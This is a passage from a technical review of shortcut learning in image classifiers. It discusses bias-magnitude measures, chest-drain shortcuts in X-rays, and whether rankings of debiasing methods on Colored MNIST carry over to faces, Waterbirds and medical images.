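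A broader survey, *Change is Hard* (2023), measured the correlation between target and bias attribute in many datasets and found that its strength varied greatly. It used normalised mutual information,

$$\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(Y)+H(A)},$$

which is 1 when the two attributes determine each other and 0 when they are independent. This is an average over all values of the bias attribute, so a strong cue in a few images can produce a low score.

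The new synthetic datasets also match their names only at some thresholds. In the "weak and rare" version, half of the images of each colour show its usual digit, so every colour has a magnitude of 0.37. This is above the threshold of 0.1 used for COCO and COMPAS, so at that threshold the prevalence is 1 and the bias is not rare.

The version with one predictive colour has a similar problem. If digits and colours are all equally common, 98% of sixes are red. The other colours then predict that a digit is not a 6, so each has a magnitude of 0.29. At a threshold of 0.1, this dataset has no neutral images either. A threshold of 0.5 gives the intended prevalences of 1 for the strong and widespread bias, 0.1 for the single colour and 0 for the weak bias.

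The accuracies still show that Learning from Failure can do serious harm when its auxiliary network learns the target. But they are weaker evidence about COCO or COMPAS, because the new datasets don't reproduce the prevalence measured in either.

### Chest X-rays

Chest X-rays contain a well-known natural shortcut. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, is often treated with a chest drain, which is visible on later X-rays. A network can learn to detect the drain and then miss the disease in untreated patients. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) cites a dataset in which more than 70% of pneumothorax cases had drains, and a 13.2% drop in sensitivity (the share of cases detected) on images without them. The 70% alone doesn't determine the bias magnitude, which also depends on how many patients without the disease have drains.

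Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, published the counts for the test set of NIH-CXR14, a large collection of chest X-rays:

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| Drain | 1,692 | 10,494 |
| No drain | 973 | 12,437 |

The disease appears in 13.9% of X-rays with a drain and 7.3% of those without. The resulting magnitudes are 0.005 and 0.007 nats, far below the threshold. Yet Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier network trained on this collection that had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a random diseased image a higher score than a random healthy one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

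If the counts are right, a cue can be very weak by this measure and still matter. But the drain labels for patients without pneumothorax came from a model trained only on patients who had it. The model found drains in 46% of the patients without pneumothorax, which seems too high. Pedersen and colleagues also inspected five images and found drains in three that were labeled drain-free. If only 5% of patients without pneumothorax had drains, a drain would have a magnitude of 0.53 nats and appear in 11% of images. The bias would then be strong but rare, as Kuang and colleagues found for COCO.

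Magnitude can also be low because a disease is rare. In the training set that Pedersen and colleagues took from PadChest, another X-ray collection, pneumothorax was almost eight times as common in images from one make of scanner as in those from the other (0.64% against 0.08%). Both makes have magnitudes below 0.003, although information about the scanner could greatly improve a network's predictions of the disease.

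### A weak cue can dominate a hard task

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) strengthened the drain shortcut by selecting X-rays so that 75% of pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the other images did not. With balanced classes, this gives a magnitude of 0.14 nats, about an eighth of the value for Colored MNIST at a ratio of 20%. A network trained in the ordinary way had an AUROC of 0.995 on aligned images and 0.23 on conflicting ones, so it usually gave a patient with a drain but no pneumothorax a higher score than a patient with pneumothorax but no drain.

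On coloured digits at a ratio of 20%, where the cue is much stronger, ordinary training got 92% of conflicting images right. The difference probably arises because a collapsed lung is harder to recognise than a digit and because Kina and Petersen had only 2,307 training images. They also kept only images in which their drain detector was confident, so the cue was unusually clear. Bias magnitude reflects none of this, because it depends only on how often cues and classes occur together.

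In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) planted noise or a small square in chest X-rays from CheXpert and skin photographs from ISIC. The table shows the difference in sensitivity between aligned and conflicting images, in percentage points, for a 75% correlation between the planted cue and the class. "Clean" training used images without the cue.

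| Images and cue | Clean | Ordinary | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, noise | 13.1 | 44.5 | 45.2 |
| X-rays, square in a fixed place | 2.0 | 38.7 | 26.1 |
| X-rays, square in a random place | 1.5 | 20.1 | 14.6 |
| Skin, noise | 40.9 | 25.3 | 45.9 |
| Skin, square in a fixed place | 5.6 | 27.3 | 20.4 |
| Skin, square in a random place | 5.0 | 18.6 | 8.6 |

Ordinary networks clearly used the squares, and JTT reduced the gap in all four of those cases, so a weak bias doesn't always make this kind of correction useless. JTT didn't help with noise, which also degrades the images and produces large gaps even after clean training. At a threshold of 0.1, a symmetric 75% correlation is weak but widespread, with a magnitude of 0.14 and a prevalence of 1. Kuang and colleagues rule out this combination because a value must exceed the threshold to count towards prevalence.

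### Many cues in one picture

Collected images also contain more cues than the images in most benchmarks. *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks* (Zhang, Fryer and colleagues) points out that collected datasets often have many correlated features, while earlier work concentrated on the most prominent ones. *BAdd* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing methods do well on a single planted attribute but struggle when several biases occur together naturally.

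A low prevalence for one attribute can therefore be misleading, because an image that is neutral for that attribute may still be aligned or conflicting for another. If a dataset had 20 independent attributes, each with a prevalence of 0.08 like skateboards in COCO, 81% of its images would carry at least one strongly biased value.

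## Do rankings on synthetic benchmarks carry over to natural shortcuts?

Rankings on synthetic benchmarks only sometimes carry over to collected images, and the size of a method's gain varies even more. When 1% of training images conflict with the cue, Learning from Failure raises accuracy on conflicting test images by 31 points for coloured digits, 3 for faces and less than 1 for action photographs. In one comparison, nine methods rank in nearly opposite orders on coloured digits and faces, but in another, ten methods rank in almost the same order on digits and chest X-rays.

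A good score on coloured digits could support three predictions about a dataset with natural shortcuts. The weakest is that the method will help there too. A stronger one is that it will help by about as much. The third is that competing methods will rank in the same order. Anyone who picks the top method from a results table is assuming the third prediction, which can fail even when the first holds, because a method can help on every dataset and still drop from first place to eighth.

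### From planted to collected

The usual datasets differ in how much their makers arranged:

| Dataset | What the makers arranged |
|---|---|
| Coloured digits | the cue itself and how often it matches the class |
| Waterbirds | the pairing of each bird with a background photograph, and how often the two match |
| BFFHQ | how often age and gender match, by choosing portraits |
| BAR | which action photographs go into training, by whether the place is typical |
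| NICO++ (objects, plants and animals) | a set of labelled settings, such as grass, rock, water and dim light |
| CelebA | nothing about the correlation, which came with the photographs |
| Chest X-rays | nothing, unless researchers select images to strengthen a correlation |

BFFHQ falls between synthetic benchmarks and natural shortcuts because its cue is natural but the correlation is planted. The same is true of many X-ray experiments, since researchers often start from a natural cue and discard images until it predicts the disease. If a method succeeds on coloured digits but fails on BFFHQ, its success has therefore failed to carry over from one planted correlation to another.

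### Does a method that helps on digits help elsewhere?

Lee and colleagues ran Learning from Failure on four of these datasets with the same tuning rule. These are its gains over ordinary training, in percentage points, at a bias-conflicting ratio of 1%:

| Dataset | Conflicting accuracy | Unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | +30.8 | +26.3 |
| Waterbirds | +24.3 | −2.6 |
| BFFHQ | +3.5 | −4.7 |
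| BAR | +0.6 | +0.8 |

Bias-conflicting accuracy rose on all four datasets, but the gain on BAR is well within sampling error. The BAR test set has 280 bias-conflicting photographs, so an accuracy near 65% has a standard error of almost three points. On Waterbirds and BFFHQ, the method lost more accuracy on bias-aligned images than it gained on bias-conflicting ones.

In the original 2020 CelebA experiments by Nam and colleagues, Learning from Failure beat ordinary training on bias-conflicting accuracy by 29 points for hair colour and 12 points for heavy make-up. Nobody planted the correlation between gender and hair colour, so this was evidence that a method developed on coloured digits could help with a natural shortcut. Shrestha and colleagues later found no such gain on CelebA, but Kuang and colleagues found that a related method, Just Train Twice, raised worst-group accuracy there.

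On BAR, Nam and colleagues reported a rise in average accuracy from 51.9% to 63.0%. They trained on typical pairings of action and place and tested on the rest, so the training data should have contained almost no conflicting images. The gain is surprising, because the method does not improve accuracy on coloured digits when the training data has no conflicting images. Imperfect sorting may have left some conflicting images in the BAR training data, or the method may have helped by emphasising difficult photographs of any kind.

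Learning from Failure shows almost no gain on BAR in the later comparison by Lee and colleagues, mainly because ordinary training did better. Ordinary training's accuracy on conflicting photographs rose from 51.9% in 2020 to 64.8%, while Learning from Failure's rose only from 63.0% to 65.4%. Both studies started from a pretrained ResNet-18, but the later training set deliberately included 13 conflicting photographs, and the tuning differed. The 2020 baseline was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points over three runs, and a weak baseline can make a method look as if it carries over well.

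One step of the method, using a network's errors to find conflicting images, does seem to carry over. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested similar signals by ranking training images on several scores and measuring how well each ranking picked out the conflicting ones. Scores based on a trained network's error or uncertainty beat random ranking on all five datasets they highlight, from coloured digits to MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs in which the indoor or outdoor scene is the cue.

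Scores based on distances between image features carried over less well. They worked on coloured digits and, to a lesser extent, on Waterbirds, but were close to random on MetaShift and on a version of UrbanCars in which an accompanying object is the cue. In that version, 5.0% of images conflict with the cue, and ranking by distance from the class centre gave an average precision of 5.2%. Dharmasiri and colleagues also report that training on a less biased selection of images did not reliably produce a more robust classifier.

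Methods that create the missing examples may carry over as well. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) includes a test on X-rays selected so that the imaging view predicts pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Adding edited X-rays with a different view made the classifier's predictions depend less on the view, without making it worse at detecting effusion. The test used a separate image generator, so the classifier could not appear robust merely by having learned artifacts from the first generator. This resembles BiasEdit's approach to coloured digits, but with a cue that occurs in hospital data.

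### Nine methods in two orders

The table gives the conflicting accuracies that Lee and colleagues published for a ratio of 0.5%, with each method's resulting rank in brackets. DFA is their own 2021 method.

| Method | Coloured digits | BFFHQ | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiasEnsemble | 64.3% (1) | 47.9% (8) | 66.0% (2) |
| Learning from Failure | 59.1% (2) | 52.5% (5) | 56.0% (4) |
| DFA | 58.0% (3) | 46.8% (9) | 56.4% (3) |
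| EnD | 29.4% (4) | 51.6% (6) | 40.7% (7) |
| Ordinary training | 27.0% (5) | 48.8% (7) | 37.2% (9) |
| Learning Not to Learn | 27.0% (6) | 53.3% (3) | 38.4% (8) |
| SoftCon | 23.4% (7) | 53.4% (2) | 77.7% (1) |
| HEX | 15.9% (8) | 52.8% (4) | 54.2% (5) |
| ReBias | 12.6% (9) | 54.5% (1) | 42.6% (6) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two such orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. With $n$ methods and no ties,

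$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a method's two ranks. For digits and BFFHQ, the squared differences add up to 216, so $r_s = 1 - 1296/720 = -0.80$. Using unbiased accuracy instead gives −0.91. Someone who chose the best of the nine methods on digits would have picked the second worst on conflicting faces.

The result depends heavily on the ratio and the second dataset. BAR has no bias labels for training, and two of the methods need them, so its column covers only seven methods.

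| Ratio | Digits and BFFHQ | Digits and Waterbirds | Digits and BAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −0.80 | 0.27 | |
| 1% | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 2% | −0.30 | −0.27 | |
| 5% | −0.93 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| 20% | 0.00 | −0.18 | 0.29 |

The agreement is closest with BAR, whose photographs are unaltered, so agreement doesn't simply decline as images become more natural. But six of the seven methods are within about three points of each other on BAR at a ratio of 1%, so their order could easily change by chance.

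Nine methods are too few to prove much. If two rankings of nine methods were unrelated, a coefficient of at least 0.70 in either direction would still occur about once in 20 comparisons. The values of −0.80 and −0.93 are beyond that limit, but the calculation assumes the nine methods are independent. BiasEnsemble, Learning from Failure and DFA all give extra weight to images that a biased network gets wrong, and they hold the top three places on digits at every ratio up to 5%. Without them, the coefficient at 0.5% is −0.77, and unrelated rankings of six methods would give a value at least that far from zero about once in ten comparisons.

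A single method can also shift the result. BiasEnsemble ranked eighth on faces at a ratio of 0.5% but first at 1%. At 0.5%, the nine methods span less than eight points on faces, and the standard deviation between runs reaches 4.4 points for one of them. At 5% they span almost 16 points, so noise is less likely to explain the reversal there.

Given these coefficients, we can't assume that the ranking on digits will hold elsewhere. They don't show that planted cues themselves change the ranking, because the cue in BFFHQ is planted too and the datasets differ in other ways. The digit task has ten classes, while the face task has two. Lee and colleagues also trained a small perceptron on digits and a ResNet-18 on faces, and changing the network might matter most for methods that rely on an auxiliary network.

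### Ten methods in nearly the same order

A medical comparison gives the opposite result. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained the same ten methods on three datasets, each with two classes and a cue that matched the class in 95% of training images:

- **Digits:** whether a handwritten digit is below 5, with thin or thick strokes as the cue.
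- **Chest X-rays:** whether an X-ray from CheXpert shows pleural effusion, with the patient's sex as the cue.
- **Eye scans:** whether a scan of the retina shows drusen, small deposits under it, with a planted image filter as the cue.

The ten methods are ordinary training, rebalancing (which repeats images from the rare combinations), and four ways of separating the cue from the target inside the network, each with and without rebalancing. One of the four uses adversarial training so that the cue can't be predicted from the network's features. The other three split the features into one part for the target and one for the cue, then penalise statistical dependence between the parts, measured by distance correlation, mutual information (MINE) or maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

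The table gives AUROC, in percent, on a test set where 95% of images conflict with the training correlation:

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Eye scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88 | 46 | 74 |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 90 |
| Adversarial | 96 | 64 | 93 |
| Adversarial, rebalanced | 96 | 72 | 92 |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 98 | 85 | 98 |
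| MINE | 98 | 85 | 97 |
| MINE, rebalanced | 97 | 84 | 97 |
| MMD | 91 | 49 | 82 |
| MMD, rebalanced | 97 | 77 | 93 |

The Spearman coefficient between method rankings is 0.98 for digits and X-rays and 0.89 for digits and eye scans, with tied methods sharing a rank. But the best method improves on ordinary training by 10 points on digits, 24 on eye scans and 39 on X-rays. Results on digits therefore predicted which methods would do well on X-rays, though not how much they would help.

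The order held up less well on a test set where the cue carried no information. There the coefficient between digits and X-rays was only 0.50, partly because all ten methods scored so close together on digits, between 95 and 98. MMD without rebalancing was one point better than ordinary training on those digits but five points worse on the X-rays.

This is not quite a test on a natural shortcut either, because Müller and Berens created the strong correlation between sex and effusion by selecting images, as the makers of BFFHQ did. Every method has the same AUROC on the original X-ray test set as on the balanced one, which suggests that sex and effusion were barely related in the original data. The ten methods are also similar to one another, and much of the agreement comes from rebalancing and MINE doing well on all three datasets.

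Still, these rankings may agree because all the corrections that Müller and Berens tested receive labels for the cue, unlike some methods in the nine-method comparison. Learning from Failure infers which images are bias-conflicting by assuming that the cue is easier to learn than the target, and ReBias assumes that the cue is visible in small patches. How well such methods work depends on whether their assumptions fit the dataset, so their ranking is more likely to change from one dataset to another.

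### Changing only the cue

Rankings can change even when the images and the task stay the same. Boland and colleagues planted different cues in the same medical images and compared several ways of altering training images at random. These are the gaps in sensitivity between aligned and conflicting images, in percentage points, when the cue matched the class 95% of the time:

| Images and cue | Ordinary | Rotating and flipping | CutMix |
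|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, noise | 93.9 | 89.9 | 97.5 |
| X-rays, square in a fixed place | 91.2 | 77.9 | 32.5 |
| X-rays, square in a random place | 79.1 | 81.3 | 14.2 |
| Skin, noise | 95.9 | 93.5 | 92.2 |
| Skin, square in a fixed place | 86.1 | 20.5 | 31.1 |
| Skin, square in a random place | 70.3 | 54.9 | 13.4 |

CutMix, which replaces part of one training image with part of another, greatly reduced the gap for squares but hardly affected it for noise. A pasted patch can add or remove a square, while noise covers the whole image. Rotating and flipping worked best for a fixed square in skin images but not in X-rays. Someone choosing a method for a natural shortcut might therefore learn more from results on a planted cue that resembles it than from results on colour. For a hospital tag, that cue could be a small local mark.

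Some natural shortcuts are correlated with genuine features of the class, unlike simple planted cues. In coloured digits, the colour doesn't depend on how a particular 7 is written. But a chest drain may be more common when a lung has collapsed severely, so it can be correlated with visible features of the disease. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, show how this correlation affects methods that penalise large weights in a linear model. If a shortcut and a genuine feature always occur together, an L1 penalty, which favours using few features, can keep the shortcut and drop the genuine feature. An L2 penalty shrinks the weights on both, so it reduces reliance on the shortcut but also loses useful information.

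### When do two benchmarks agree?

Benchmark results also conflict beyond digits and faces. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) examined results for 22 methods and found that worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA and negatively correlated with those on NICO++. Deep Feature Reweighting was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++. Delzer and Bender found a similar reversal, in which the same method was the weakest correction on synthetic squares and the second best on ovarian follicles.

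Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

1. **Ordinary training must fail on some groups.** They measure this by the standard deviation of an ordinary network's accuracy across groups.
2. **The benchmark must separate methods.** The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
3. **It must agree with similar benchmarks more than with dissimilar ones.** They call this convergent validity.

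The third requirement needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues use the difficulty that the correlation adds to the task, which they estimate by training the same network twice. One network, $M_{ERM}$, gets ordinary training. For the other, $M_{RW}$, they weight each image in inverse proportion to the size of its group, so the shortcut pays off less. They then compare the probabilities that the two networks give to the correct labels in the worst test group:

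$$K = \log \frac{P(Y^{WG} \mid X^{WG}, M_{RW})}{P(Y^{WG} \mid X^{WG}, M_{ERM})}.$$

Here $X^{WG}$ and $Y^{WG}$ are the images and labels of that group. If the ordinary network gives a single image's correct label a probability of 10% and the reweighted network gives it 60%, the natural logarithm of the ratio is 1.79. A value near 0 means discouraging the shortcut makes little difference.

Unlike bias magnitude, $K$ depends on how easy the cue and the target are to learn. In Waterbirds, $K$ fell when Bell and colleagues added noise to the backgrounds, because the cue became less useful, and rose when they added noise to the birds.

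For each benchmark, they plotted its agreement with the others against the difference in $K$ and took the downward slope as its convergent validity. A slope of 0.41 means the correlation between two benchmarks' results drops by 0.41 for each unit of difference in $K$.

| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
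| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |

ImageNetBG, a set of object photographs with correlated backgrounds, fails all three requirements. Colored MNIST does very well on the first two but has lower convergent validity than Waterbirds or CelebA. The values of $K$ don't follow the order from planted to collected shortcuts. Waterbirds uses pasted birds, but its $K$ is much closer to that of the CheXpert X-rays than to that of CelebA. The correlation also adds more difficulty in CelebA than in Colored MNIST.

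The Colored MNIST row almost certainly describes the two-class dataset from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, whereas most results on bias-conflicting accuracy use a ten-class version. Bell and colleagues cite that paper for Colored MNIST, and their best worst-group accuracy is 71.09%, just below the 75% that perfect digit recognition would reach on the two-class version. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* uses the same two-class dataset and compares only methods that exceed 70% on it. Convergent validity has not been measured for the ten-class version, BFFHQ or BAR.

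Some of the slopes also come from only a handful of benchmarks each, including Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds that Bell and colleagues built as a check. Waterbirds and Citybirds have the same $K$ and are expected to agree, which makes both slopes steeper.

$K$ may also partly reflect class imbalance. Weighting small groups more heavily helps a rare class even if the cue plays no role. On CheXpert, the best method was a loss designed to correct for class imbalance, so the apparent similarity to Waterbirds may have little to do with shortcuts. A check by Bell and colleagues reduces this concern somewhat. They gave a dataset of animals and plants the same group sizes as Waterbirds but a cue that networks could hardly learn, and $K$ was only 0.22.

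### Choosing a method by the nearest benchmark

Bell and colleagues advise anyone with a new dataset to calculate its $K$, find the valid benchmark with the closest value and use the method that does best there. They tested this by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new one. The method chosen this way had the highest worst-group accuracy in five cases, including a tie on NICO++.

The average over the eight datasets is less favourable to picking the method from the nearest benchmark, which gives a mean worst-group accuracy of 71.8%. Using ReSample, the method with the best average over the valid benchmarks, on every dataset gives 72.3%, and using Group DRO, the best method over all benchmarks, gives 71.5%. Most of the nearest-benchmark rule's shortfall comes from MetaShift, the only photograph dataset whose nearest benchmark was Colored MNIST. LISA, the best method on Colored MNIST,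 reached 72.3% on MetaShift, against 80.0% for ReSample.

The test closest to practical use was Dollar Street, a set of household photographs from around the world. Models have to recognise 42 kinds of object, and the groups are geographic regions. The nearest benchmark was NICO++, and the best method on that benchmark reached 59.25% in Dollar Street's worst region, compared with 58.81% for ReSample and 58.65% for Group DRO. A gain of at most 0.6 points is weak support for the rule. Bell and colleagues also found a low $K$ for Dollar Street, which suggests that something other than a shortcut causes most of the errors in the worst region.

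Their results better support a simpler choice, such as resampling, reweighting, Group DRO or a method that retrains the classifier, all of which had consistently high worst-group accuracy across benchmarks. Rebalancing was also among the stronger methods in the medical comparison by Müller and Berens. However, these methods need group labels, which newly collected datasets often lack.

### Pretrained models

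The choice of starting network can matter more than the choice of correction. In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025), simply fine-tuning DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on unlabelled images, beat all the earlier robustness methods it was compared with on both Waterbirds and MetaShift, but fine-tuning the same architecture pretrained on ImageNet did not. Rankings of corrections for small networks trained from scratch may therefore be a poor guide to which system would work best now.

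Pretraining doesn't remove the problem. On a task with 200 bird species, DINOv2's accuracy fell from 91.6% on ordinary photographs to 68.4% on birds with unfamiliar backgrounds. Improvements to pretrained models also don't carry over to every benchmark. *$A^2$* (2026) uses a small DINOv2 model to choose which part of an image to keep and a large one to classify it. Compared with using the large model on the full image, this raised worst-group accuracy on three of five benchmarks.

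*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) may explain which results carry over. It groups Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA because their cues are simple and their correlations change sharply between training and test data, which favours methods that use group information. Subtler cues that involve many features may not meet these conditions. If so, a method could work on both Colored MNIST and CelebA, where the shortcut is natural, and still fail on photographs with a less obvious cue.

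A test with CLIP models fits this account. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) introduces a diagnostic to predict whether masking will make a model more or less robust. For five of six CLIP models, its prediction was right on all three datasets used to design it: Waterbirds, UrbanCars and CelebA. For the sixth, it was wrong only on Waterbirds. On MetaShift, where the cue is spread over 11 kinds of scene, it was wrong for all six models.
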